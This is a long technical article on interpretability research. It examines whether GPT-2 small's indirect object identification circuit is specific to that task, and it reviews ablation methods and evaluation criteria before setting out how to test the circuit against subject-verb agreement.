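# Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task: ablating the indirect object identification circuit and measuring unrelated tasks

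## Circuits, ablation and the indirect object identification circuit

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. Researchers find and check circuits mainly by ablation, which means disabling some of a model's parts and measuring how its behaviour changes. The standard example in a language model is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes it as the field's nearest thing to ground truth for a realistic language model, and as the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside such models.

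"Interpretability in the Wild" did not test whether the indirect object identification circuit is specific to its task, meaning that a model without it would lose this one ability and little else. To see why this is a separate claim, readers need some background on how GPT-2 small works and what the paper measured.

### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, so it has 144 heads in total. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

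These components communicate through the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the list and adds its output back, and the model computes the logits from the final state. The stream is a running sum that does no processing of its own, so whatever one component adds stays available to later components unless something actively cancels it. Nothing in the design reserves a head's output for one purpose, so a signal that helps with names is equally available to later heads that do something else.

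An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a vector called the query at the current position, and a vector called the key at that position and each earlier one. The better the query matches a key, the more the head "attends" to that key's position. The head then writes a transformed copy of the information at the positions it attends to into the stream at the current position. Which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are computed separately, so an earlier component can redirect a head's attention without changing how the head transforms what it copies. The IOI circuit depends on this. MLP blocks, by contrast, process each position separately.

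### What an ablation removes

Researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph they hold responsible for a behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary for the task, in which case performance should collapse, while ablating the complement tests whether the circuit is sufficient, in which case performance should hold up.

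*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps produce the lost behaviour. Unlike in a lesion study, the experimenter must also choose what replaces the disabled component's output, because later layers of the transformer still take it as input. This choice determines how much the ablation removes.

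*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes a head's output on input $x$ as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is the difference from that average. This notation makes the ablation options easy to compare.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ together. It asks how the model fares when the component contributes nothing at all.
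- Mean ablation sets the output to $\mu$, which removes only the variation. It asks how far the model relied on the component to tell one input in the reference set from another.
- Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input $x'$, which is $\mu + \delta(x')$. It asks whether it matters which input the component was responding to.

On IOI, the choice of ablation method changes the task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues point out that with zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the averaged activations already lead the model to produce a name, so the circuit only has to pick the right one.

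None of these methods removes a component cleanly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from a replacement value. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" later layers by giving them information that belongs to another input or contradicts the rest of the residual stream. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage on IOI. For the median component, this value did 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation and 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore seems to come from disrupting later layers rather than from deleting information.

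### The circuit on one sentence

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the IOI circuit by working backwards from the model's output. They mainly used path patching, in which they replaced what one head sends along a chosen route with what it would have sent on a different sentence, then measured how much the answer got worse. The algorithm they found identifies the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

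In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. The circuit's computation starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before and at what position.

At the end of the sentence, on the word "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) read this information by attending to the second "John". They write a signal that feeds into the queries of the next group of heads and makes those heads attend less to John. The signal carries both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Patching in outputs from altered sentences separated the two effects, and in a linear fit to the results, position counted for more than twice as much as identity.

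Name Mover Heads are also active at "to", where they attend to earlier names and copy them into the prediction. They attend mostly to "Mary" because the S-Inhibition Heads reduce their attention to "John". A test of this copying simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was on more than 95% of trials for each of the three Name Mover Heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

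Besides these core heads, the circuit has Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, which provide a second way to detect that "John" is repeated. At "went", the word after the first "John", the Previous Token Heads record that the preceding token was "John". Induction Heads at the second "John" match on that record, attend to "went", and write their own signal about the duplication. Finding induction heads in this role was a surprise because they were already known for a different one. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, they raise the score of B when A appears again.

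Negative Name Mover Heads work like Name Movers with the sign reversed, so they lower the score of the name they attend to. "Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that this may make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. Backup Name Mover Heads normally do little to move the right name to the output, but they take over when an experimenter ablates the regular Name Movers.

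| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
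| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies by head |

That makes 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues put at 1.1% of the model. They calculate this percentage over pairs of a head and a token position. Head 9.9, for example, belongs to the circuit only at "to". Counted as whole heads, the circuit is 26 out of 144, or 18%, which makes it a much less precise target for ablation. The position-based definition is also hard to apply to text that has no second "John".

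The circuit contains no MLP blocks because the analysis covered only attention heads and left everything else running. Yet knocking out the first MLP block makes the model prefer the wrong name on average, and so does knocking out the other eleven together. The 26 heads explain how information about names moves between positions, but a good deal of the processing around them remains unexplained.

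### Averaging over three unrelated names

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for their knockouts because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Averaging over other IOI sentences would not fully disable a Duplicate Token Head. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging removes the information about which name is repeated, but the head's output would still indicate that one is.

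So they built a second set of sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Rachel gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no single name is the right answer. They also computed the averages separately for each template, because a given token position might hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. They wanted each knocked-out head to keep supplying its usual grammatical information.

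*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that the ranking of heads by their effect can depend heavily on how the prompts are corrupted. With symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones, a standard ranking leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompts have three unrelated names instead, one of the four, head 5.5, ranks second.

### Three criteria and the 87% figure

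Wang and colleagues measure performance by logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, averaged over many IOI sentences. Zero would mean no preference between the names. The full model averages 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John", because a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

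Write $F(M)$ for the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ for the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit knocked out. The authors' criterion of faithfulness is that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It came to 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit on its own keeps 87% of the model's performance. (The figure depends on the details of the ablation.)

A circuit can be faithful and still be incomplete. "Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a naive circuit of 13 heads, which omits the Backup and Negative Name Movers and has fewer Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. It came within about 0.1 of the full model, making it more faithful than the paper's more detailed circuit. Redundancy makes this possible. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task. A circuit that includes only one of them would be perfectly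 faithful but would leave out half of the explanation.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect components missing from the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, knocking out $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should stay small. If the model has a spare sub-circuit that the researcher missed, removing the one in $C$ will severely reduce the circuit's performance but not the model's. There are too many subsets to test them all, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tests a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap, found sets where it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the model's entire logit difference. The two quantities differ only in what lies outside the circuit, so once those heads are removed, the outside components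 matter a great deal for IOI.

Minimality is the requirement that the circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each node $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes such that removing $v$ along with $K$ has a much different effect from removing $K$ alone, meaning that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the full model's logit difference, though some only narrowly. For example, removing Backup Name Mover 9.0 changed $F$ from 0.45 to 0.41.

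### Knocking out the circuit itself

The 87% measures sufficiency, because it comes from disabling everything outside the circuit. It does not show how well GPT-2 small would do at IOI without the circuit. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers this case in principle, since setting $K$ to all of $C$ would compare the model without its circuit to an empty circuit, but they report no result for that knockout.

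"Interpretability in the Wild" reports a closely related result that is a reason for caution. Knocking out all three Name Mover Heads in the full model should have severely impaired it if these heads were indispensable, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. This result led to the discovery of the Backup heads. Other knockouts appear to have larger effects. Removing all four S-Inhibition Heads leaves a logit difference of 0.24, and removing the three Duplicate Token Heads leaves 0.60. But those measurements come from the isolated circuit, where all the other heads that might have compensated were already disabled.

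Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treated the IOI circuit as a set of edges and removed it from the model. This did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, whether they drew those circuits from the whole model or only from the edges outside the IOI circuit. However, the IOI circuit failed a stricter test. If it were solely responsible for the task, the model's scores without it should be statistically independent of its scores with it. They were not, so some of the information the model uses for IOI survives the removal.

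In the same experiments, when Shi and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with activations from corrupted sentences, ablating the entire model hurt performance less than ablating the circuit alone. This makes the size of the damage hard to interpret. The anomaly did not occur with zero ablation.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a starker result, though for different circuits. Senthil Kumar lightly retrained eight models, including GPT-2 small, so that IOI ran through fewer connections, and then removed the entire resulting circuit. Median accuracy at choosing between the two names fell from 0.99 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. Removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. So an IOI circuit can be fully necessary, at least in a model trained to concentrate the task. The evidence is weaker for the 26 heads in the original GPT-2 small, because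 removing them hurts IOI performance more than removing a random circuit does but doesn't eliminate it.

All of these results, for both sufficiency and necessity, come from IOI sentences. $F$ is defined as an average over text generated from 15 templates about two people and an object, and faithfulness, completeness and minimality are all differences between values of $F$. The same 26 heads could therefore also be essential for choosing between "is" and "are" without changing any of the three scores.

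## What it means for a circuit to be specific to its task

If ablating the IOI circuit severely impairs performance on IOI but not on subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet"), the circuit looks specific to IOI. If performance on both tasks drops severely, the circuit looks like something more general that IOI depends on. But some meanings of "specific" are much stronger than others, and an ablation experiment cannot support all of them.

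### Three strengths of the claim

$D_T(C)$ denotes the fraction of the intact model's above-chance performance on task $T$ that ablating circuit $C$ removes.

- The comparative claim is that ablation harms the target task much more than it harms other tasks, so $D_{\text{IOI}}(C)$ is well above $D_T(C)$ for each control task $T$.
- The containment claim is that ablation ruins the target task and leaves unrelated tasks unharmed, so $D_{\text{IOI}}(C)$ is large and $D_T(C)$ is close to zero.
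- The exclusivity claim is that the components in $C$ do nothing else, on any text.

The containment claim has to include the damage to IOI. A head that did nothing at all would also leave every other task unharmed.

Ablation can support the comparative and containment claims, but only for the tasks the experimenter measures. If the model still performs subject-verb agreement after the IOI circuit is ablated, that is evidence only about agreement. To extend the result to unrelated tasks in general, the experimenter needs to test a varied sample of them and define "unrelated" beforehand. Otherwise the claim is unfalsifiable, because any control task that gets worse can be reclassified as related. For IOI, the known algorithm supplies such a definition. It detects the repeated name and copies the other one, so ablation may well impair other tasks that involve repetition or copying. Subject-verb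 agreement involves neither, because it requires moving the subject's number to the verb's position.

An ablation test can refute the exclusivity claim by finding one other task that the ablation damages, but it can't establish the claim, because there are always more tasks to test. An unharmed task also doesn't show that the model normally performs it without the circuit, since other components may compensate for the loss. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, a philosophical paper on how scientists identify the parts of a mechanism, give the example of the kidneys. Both normally help to regulate the concentration of the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration barely changes. Similarly, when the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are ablated, its Backup Name Mover Heads take over on IOI. The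 same could happen on a control task, so even a perfect containment result would show only that the model can do that task without the circuit.

### From damage to mechanism

Researchers seldom write out the steps from "ablating $C$ destroys IOI" to "$C$ is the IOI mechanism". The argument needs something like the following premises.

1. Ablating $C$ destroys the model's performance on IOI.
2. The damage comes from losing what $C$ computes, and not from replacement values that confuse later layers.
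3. Ablating other sets of components of the same size and kind does much less damage.
4. $C$ still performs IOI when everything outside it is ablated.
5. What $C$ contributes is something that IOI needs and unrelated tasks do not.

Damage to a task after ablating a circuit $C$ is not enough to show that $C$ is specific to that task. The damage might be an artefact of the ablation method, or removing any similarly large part of the network might cause it. $C$ might also be one small step in a process that mostly runs elsewhere in the network. In the original GPT-2 small, the damage is also incomplete, because the model keeps some of its ability to do indirect object identification (IOI) after the circuit's 26 heads are removed.

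A researcher can check all four using only the IOI dataset, so even if they held perfectly, they couldn't show whether $C$ does something specific to IOI. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case finding it reveals little about how the model performs that one. *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of the Mechanistic Validity website on standards of evidence for interpretability, recommends calling a circuit that is necessary and sufficient, but has no evidence of specificity, a "real mechanism, not shown task-specific".

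### A component that everything passes through

Suppose every computation in the model depends on a component $B$. In GPT-2 small, the state of the residual stream at a token's position before the first layer is very similar to such a component. Replacing that state at "Mary" with an average prevents every later head from recovering the name.

$B$ is necessary for IOI, and ablating it does more damage than ablating random sets of components, because most of them are not bottlenecks. Adding $B$ to the IOI circuit also satisfies Wang and colleagues' criteria. Faithfulness doesn't drop, because $B$ was already running when the circuit was tested without it. $B$ meets the minimality criterion more convincingly than any attention head, since removing it from the circuit eliminates the logit difference. The completeness criterion is met too, because removing $B$ damages the circuit and the full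 model alike, so the gap between them stays small. A component with no special connection to IOI therefore passes every test that uses only IOI sentences. A single measurement on subject-verb agreement would show that $B$ isn't specific to IOI, because ablating it would make agreement collapse too.

The first MLP block may be important to IOI without being specific to it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, knocking out this block damaged IOI performance more than knocking out the three Name Mover Heads. Judged by damage alone, the block is the better candidate for the IOI mechanism. Hardly anyone would call it that, probably because they suspect that a block so early in the model serves nearly every task. This suspicion is about specificity, and knockouts on IOI sentences cannot confirm it.

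Mechanistic Validity compares the bottleneck to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line is not part of any particular manufacturing process. The comparison draws on the philosopher Carl Craver's notion of constitutive relevance, the relation between a mechanism and its true parts. Under Craver's test for this relation, mutual manipulability, interfering with the part should change the behaviour, and setting off the behaviour should change what the part is doing.

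The comparison is useful but proves less than it appears to, because the website presents mutual manipulability as a condition that every part must meet, while Craver and colleagues insist that it was only ever a sufficient condition. Their counterexample is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. Without the bracket, pedalling gets the rider nowhere. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and adjusting the bracket can't drive the bicycle along a flat road. The bracket is clearly part of the drive train even though it fails the test in one direction.

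For Craver and colleagues, a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. A power line arguably does not qualify, because it supplies the process without carrying the product from one stage to the next. The residual stream at "Mary", however, carries the name that the model has to output. By this standard, $B$ is part of how GPT-2 small performs IOI, even though it is also part of how the model performs everything else. Craver and colleagues define a mechanism by what it does, and one part can belong to many mechanisms.

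"$C$ is the IOI mechanism" can therefore mean either that $C$ is how the model performs IOI, or that $C$ is dedicated to IOI and could be removed without losing much else. Only the second meaning requires $C$ to be specific to IOI. That meaning matters to anyone who hopes to edit or disable a single ability. Li and Subramani name model editing and safety interventions as applications that assume this kind of modularity.

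### Properties that specificity is easily confused with

Most of the standard ways to evaluate a circuit stay within the target task. For the IOI circuit they work as follows.

| Property | What the experimenter ablates | Tasks measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The circuit | IOI | The intact model |
| Sufficiency | Everything outside the circuit | IOI | The intact model |
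| Minimality | One part of the circuit | IOI | The circuit with that part kept |
| Consistency | Nothing; the circuit is traced afresh on each example | IOI | Circuits from other IOI examples |
| Beating a random circuit | The circuit, then a random set of equal size | IOI | Damage from the random set |
| Specificity | The circuit | IOI and control tasks | Damage on each task |

Minimality, the criterion that sounds closest to specificity, requires only that every part of the circuit be useful for IOI. Those parts may also be used in other tasks, so a minimal circuit could share every head with the circuit for subject-verb agreement.

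Consistency means that the same components appear across examples of a task. Li and Subramani measured it on six tasks, including IOI, in five models. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the highest-scoring 10% of components, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. With one of their two attribution methods, this shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

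A circuit can be consistent without being necessary for the task. On a Boolean logic task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating random components. Consistency may also be misleading as evidence of specificity, because a bottleneck that appears in the circuit for every prompt of any kind would also appear in the circuit for every IOI prompt.

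The comparison with a random circuit causes the most confusion because some researchers call it specificity. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that prunes GPT-2 small's connections down to a circuit. To check for "specificity", Khadka replaced each circuit with a random subgraph of the same size and measured how well the subgraph reproduced the model's predictions on the same behaviour. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than cutting every connection. The random subgraphs scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours held out of training.

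This shows that the choice of connections matters, not just their number, but it doesn't show that they matter for only one behaviour. One of the seven was subject-verb agreement, and IOI was among the behaviours used in training, so Khadka had circuits for both tasks in the same model. In this check, Khadka did not ablate either circuit and measure the other task.

Mechanistic Validity also calls the random baseline the most common specificity control, although its protocol asks for damage to be measured on at least one unrelated task as well. Li and Subramani make a similar comparison, ablating random components of the same number and kinds, but count it as part of necessity. Their classification is better, because a circuit can pass this control without being specific to IOI. Removing any 26 heads may hurt a model somewhat, so the control is needed to show that the circuit matters for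 IOI beyond its size. But a circuit made up of general-purpose heads would pass easily on IOI and on every other task, because a random draw would miss most of those heads.

### Shi and colleagues' tests

Of the hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues ran, the easiest to mistake for a test of specificity is the strict one on whether a model's scores with and without the circuit are statistically independent. In symbols, the null hypothesis of this independence test is

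$$s(\overline{C}(X);Y) \perp\!\!\!\perp s(M(X);Y),$$

where $X$ is a random input from the task, $Y$ its correct answer, $M$ the full model, $\overline{C}$ the model with the circuit removed, and $s$ the score (for IOI, the logit difference).

Each IOI sentence yields two scores, one from the intact model and one from the model without its circuit. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two scores are associated, using a statistic that also detects non-linear relationships, and then shuffled the pairing many times to see how often chance alone produced an association as strong. If the sentences that were easier for the intact model are still easier after the removal, some of the original mechanism must have survived.

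A circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis. (The caption of the paper's results table reverses the meaning of the tick marks, but the text and the p-values confirm this reading.) The IOI circuit fails, with a p-value of 0.01. A circuit for induction, which continues repeated sequences in a small two-layer model, passes with a p-value of 0.669. Failing means that the association is detectable, though it may be small. A pass is not conclusive, because Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real association.

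Passing or failing the independence test doesn't show whether a circuit is used for other tasks, because the test compares the model's scores before and after the circuit is removed only on IOI sentences. Suppose GPT-2 small had two separate circuits for IOI and used neither for anything else. Removing one would leave the other working, so the removed circuit would fail the test despite being specific to IOI. Removing a bottleneck that every task depends on might leave the model without the information it needs for any of them. Its IOI scores could then be unrelated to the original ones, and the bottleneck would pass the test even though removing it also disabled every other task.

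The rest of the tests have the same limitation:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outscore each other on a given sentence. The IOI circuit came out ahead on only 24% of sentences, so it failed.
- Minimality compares the effect of removing each of the circuit's edges with that of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. IOI failed again, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness.
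- Sufficiency compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Here IOI did well, and was significantly more faithful even than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model.
- Partial necessity is the comparison with removing random circuits, which IOI passed.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits, two of which, the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They tested each circuit on its own dataset and did not measure how ablating one affects performance on the other's task.

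### Specificity to a variable

Specificity can also apply to the information a component carries. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3* distinguishes behavioural specificity, where ablation does not impair other tasks, from representational specificity, where intervening on one variable does not change another.

In a sentence that begins "The author who thanked the editors", the verb should agree with "author". A researcher might suspect that certain directions in an MLP block's activations encode the subject's number. She copies the values along those directions from a sentence about several authors and checks whether the model switches from "is" to "are". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials on which it switches as predicted. She then repeats the analysis to test whether the same directions encode the number of the object, "editors". If they encode the subject's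 number specifically, accuracy should be high for the subject and near zero for the object. The website illustrates this with made-up scores of 0.48 and 0.04.

In the original IOI work, Wang and colleagues suspected that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position information differed. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs did. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. So on IOI sentences, the signal from these heads is quite specific to position.

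That leaves open which tasks use the signal. A near-zero score on the control variable does rule out that the intervention merely disrupts everything. Mechanistic Validity also treats it as ruling out that the component is a hub for many computations, which seems too strong, because many tasks may need the same variable. A clean representation of the subject's number could serve both verb agreement and the choice between "himself" and "themselves", in which case ablating it would harm both. Conversely, a component might mix the subject's number with the object's and still matter only for choosing verbs, which would make it behaviourally specific without being representationally specific.

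### What Wang and colleagues claimed

"Interpretability in the Wild" does not claim that the IOI circuit is specific to IOI. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", which allows it to be responsible for other behaviors too. Their ablation method even assumes that the heads have other uses. It averages separately for each template to preserve a head's grammatical information, which makes sense only if the heads carry such information.

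They also warn against assuming that a component's best-known function is its only one. After finding induction heads in a previously undescribed role, they conclude that "mainline functionality of a component does not always give a full picture". The same caution applies to the roles they discovered, since a head that moves names in IOI sentences may do something else in other text. In an appendix, they report that most of the Name Mover, Backup and Negative heads also appear to affect next-token prediction on repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggests to them that these heads are "involved beyond the IOI task".

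"Interpretability in the Wild" therefore reported evidence against the exclusivity claim when it introduced the circuit. That evidence doesn't settle the comparative or containment claims, because a head can contribute to many predictions and still be dispensable for most of them. The only way to find out whether the IOI heads are dispensable for subject-verb agreement is to ablate them and measure agreement.

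## How to run the test on the indirect object identification circuit

The test measures GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI and on subject-verb agreement (SVA) under three conditions: with the model intact, with the IOI circuit ablated, and with the same number of randomly chosen heads ablated. If the circuit is specific to IOI, ablating it should reduce accuracy much more on IOI than on SVA, and the drop on SVA should be about the same as when random heads are ablated. The measurements are fairly easy to collect, but the control task, positions, replacement values and score are hard to choose, because any of these choices can decide whether the circuit looks specific.

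### Step 1: Choose the control task

The Mechanistic Validity website gives two recommendations for choosing a control task that seem to conflict. *Internal Validity*, a page from May 2026, says the control must be related to the target task, so for IOI, subject-verb agreement (SVA) is an informative control and modular arithmetic is a trivial one. *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* says the control must differ from the target in computational structure, and suggests the greater-than task and gendered pronouns for IOI.

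Both recommendations make sense, because tasks can resemble each other in their text or in the computation they require. SVA and IOI both use ordinary English sentences but require different computations. *Criterion C3* also accepts IOI as a control for an SVA circuit, so it would be odd to reject SVA as a control for the IOI circuit.

| Control task | Relation to IOI | If ablation harms it | If ablation leaves it unharmed |
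|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Shares repeat detection and copying | The circuit serves a shared step, as its algorithm predicts | Strong evidence of specificity |
| SVA | Similar text, different computation | Evidence against the containment claim | The model can handle agreement without these heads |
| Greater-than | Different subject matter and computation | Evidence against the containment claim, with a caveat about repetition | Little evidence about grammar |
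| Modular arithmetic | Almost nothing in common | Unlikely to happen, because GPT-2 small probably cannot do the task | No evidence, because the model had nothing to lose |

The greater-than task has one clear advantage, which is that researchers have already published a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. The caveat is that "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" repeats both "the year" and the century. Repetition is what the IOI circuit's Duplicate Token and Induction Heads respond to, so damage there might come from a shared step after all. SVA sentences can avoid repeated words and names altogether. A suitable minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, is:

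- "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is".
- "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are".

The dataset should also include versions with "cabinets". Otherwise, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get every singular sentence right without finding the subject. Singular and plural subjects should be equally common, so that a model that always answers "are" scores 50%.

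An unbalanced dataset can be misleading. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched GPT-2 small for a subject-verb agreement circuit, starting with prompts like "Alice", where the model should prefer "walks" to "walk". Every subject in these prompts was singular, so heads that raised "walks" after any subject would have looked like an agreement circuit. The search found 12 heads that scored 65%, compared with 70% for the full model. When Africa extended the circuit to plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", it scored 53%, compared with 88% for the full model.

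The intact model also needs to do well on the control, or an ablation will have little performance to remove. Africa reports accuracies of 63% and 70% on the basic prompts in two sets of results, only 13 and 20 points above chance. A bare name probably doesn't give the model enough indication that a present-tense verb comes next. Fuller sentence frames are better, and the experimenter should check the baseline on them before ablating anything.

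Both tasks should use the same scoring rule. The simplest is a forced choice, which counts the model as correct if it scores the right name or verb form above the wrong one. Wang and colleagues report 99.3% on IOI under this rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model on its own run of the task, so it isn't safe to compare a baseline from one paper with an ablated score from another. Li and Subramani use a stricter rule that requires the right answer to be the model's most likely next token overall. Chance accuracy is then close to zero instead of 50%, and a model can fail IOI by predicting "the" even if it scores "Mary" above "John".

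### Step 2: Decide where to ablate

Each of the IOI circuit's 26 nodes is a pair of a head and a token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, list the five positions that Wang and colleagues used to describe the task: the indirect object, the two mentions of the subject, the word after the first mention, and the final word. The nodes occupy three of these, with 17 heads at the final word, seven at the second mention of the subject, and two at the word after the first mention. "The keys to the cabinet" has a final word but no repeated name, so nine of the 26 nodes have no corresponding position in it.

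One solution is to ablate the 26 heads at every position. This works on any text, but it removes much more than the circuit Wang and colleagues defined. In their 14-token example sentence about Mary and John, it disables 364 head-position pairs instead of 26. If performance on subject-verb agreement (SVA) then gets worse, the cause may be something a head does at "keys", a kind of position the circuit doesn't cover.

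There is good evidence that the same component can do different things at different positions. Haklay and colleagues used two methods to rank the connections in GPT-2 small by their importance to IOI, one of which let positive and negative effects at different positions cancel out. The choice of method changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%.

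A narrower solution is to map positions from one task to the other. The final word is easy to map because the model predicts the next word from there in both tasks. Ablating the 17 heads at that position cleanly tests the part of the circuit that produces the answer. Mapping positions for the other nine heads would require something like Haklay and colleagues' schemas, which label stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", so that sentences of different lengths can share positions.

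The schemas were designed for examples of one task, and a label may not mean the same thing in two tasks. The second "John" corresponds grammatically to "keys" because each is the subject of its clause. But the seven heads act at the second "John" because the name appeared earlier in the sentence, and "keys" did not, so ablating the heads at "keys" would test a different hypothesis.

The experimenter could instead write SVA sentences that contain the missing positions, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John said that the keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "were". The experimenter could then ablate exactly the original 26 nodes. But neither mention of John matters for choosing the verb, so ablating the nine earlier nodes would probably be harmless whatever those heads do elsewhere, and a good result would be little evidence that those nodes are specific to the IOI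 task.

Another choice is whether to ablate heads or cut connections. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, including any that help with agreement. Cutting only the circuit's own connections leaves the head's other connections intact, so the circuit is more likely to look specific. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which its discoverers specified it, and they note that Wang and colleagues specified connections but tested heads.

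The choice of which connections to keep can greatly affect accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits in isolation by setting everything else to zero. In the larger models, accuracy was 35–90% when each selected component kept all its outgoing connections, but at most 0.5% when it kept only the selected ones.

Ablating whole heads at every position is the best choice for the main test because it shows whether someone could remove these heads without losing much besides IOI. It is also a demanding test for a circuit to pass. If SVA gets worse, repeating the test with ablation only at the final word would help locate the problem. Whichever positions the experimenter chooses, they should be the same for IOI, SVA and the random heads.

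### Step 3: Choose the replacement values

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats the rule for replacing activations as part of what is being evaluated, along with the circuit. In a test across two tasks the rule matters even more, because a value that is neutral in one kind of sentence may be very strange in another. There are four main options:

- Averages over IOI-style sentences with three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues used. On IOI, these test whether the model needs to know which name is repeated. On SVA, they make each head behave as though it had just read about three people, and the resulting damage may come from this misleading input.
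- Averages over SVA sentences. If half the subjects are singular and half plural, the average favours neither, so this tests whether the heads carry information about the subject's number. Anything they contribute equally to every SVA sentence stays in place.
- Averages over general text, such as a large sample of web pages. These test whether the model needs the heads to respond to the current text at all. The same values work for both tasks, so a single altered model can take both tests.
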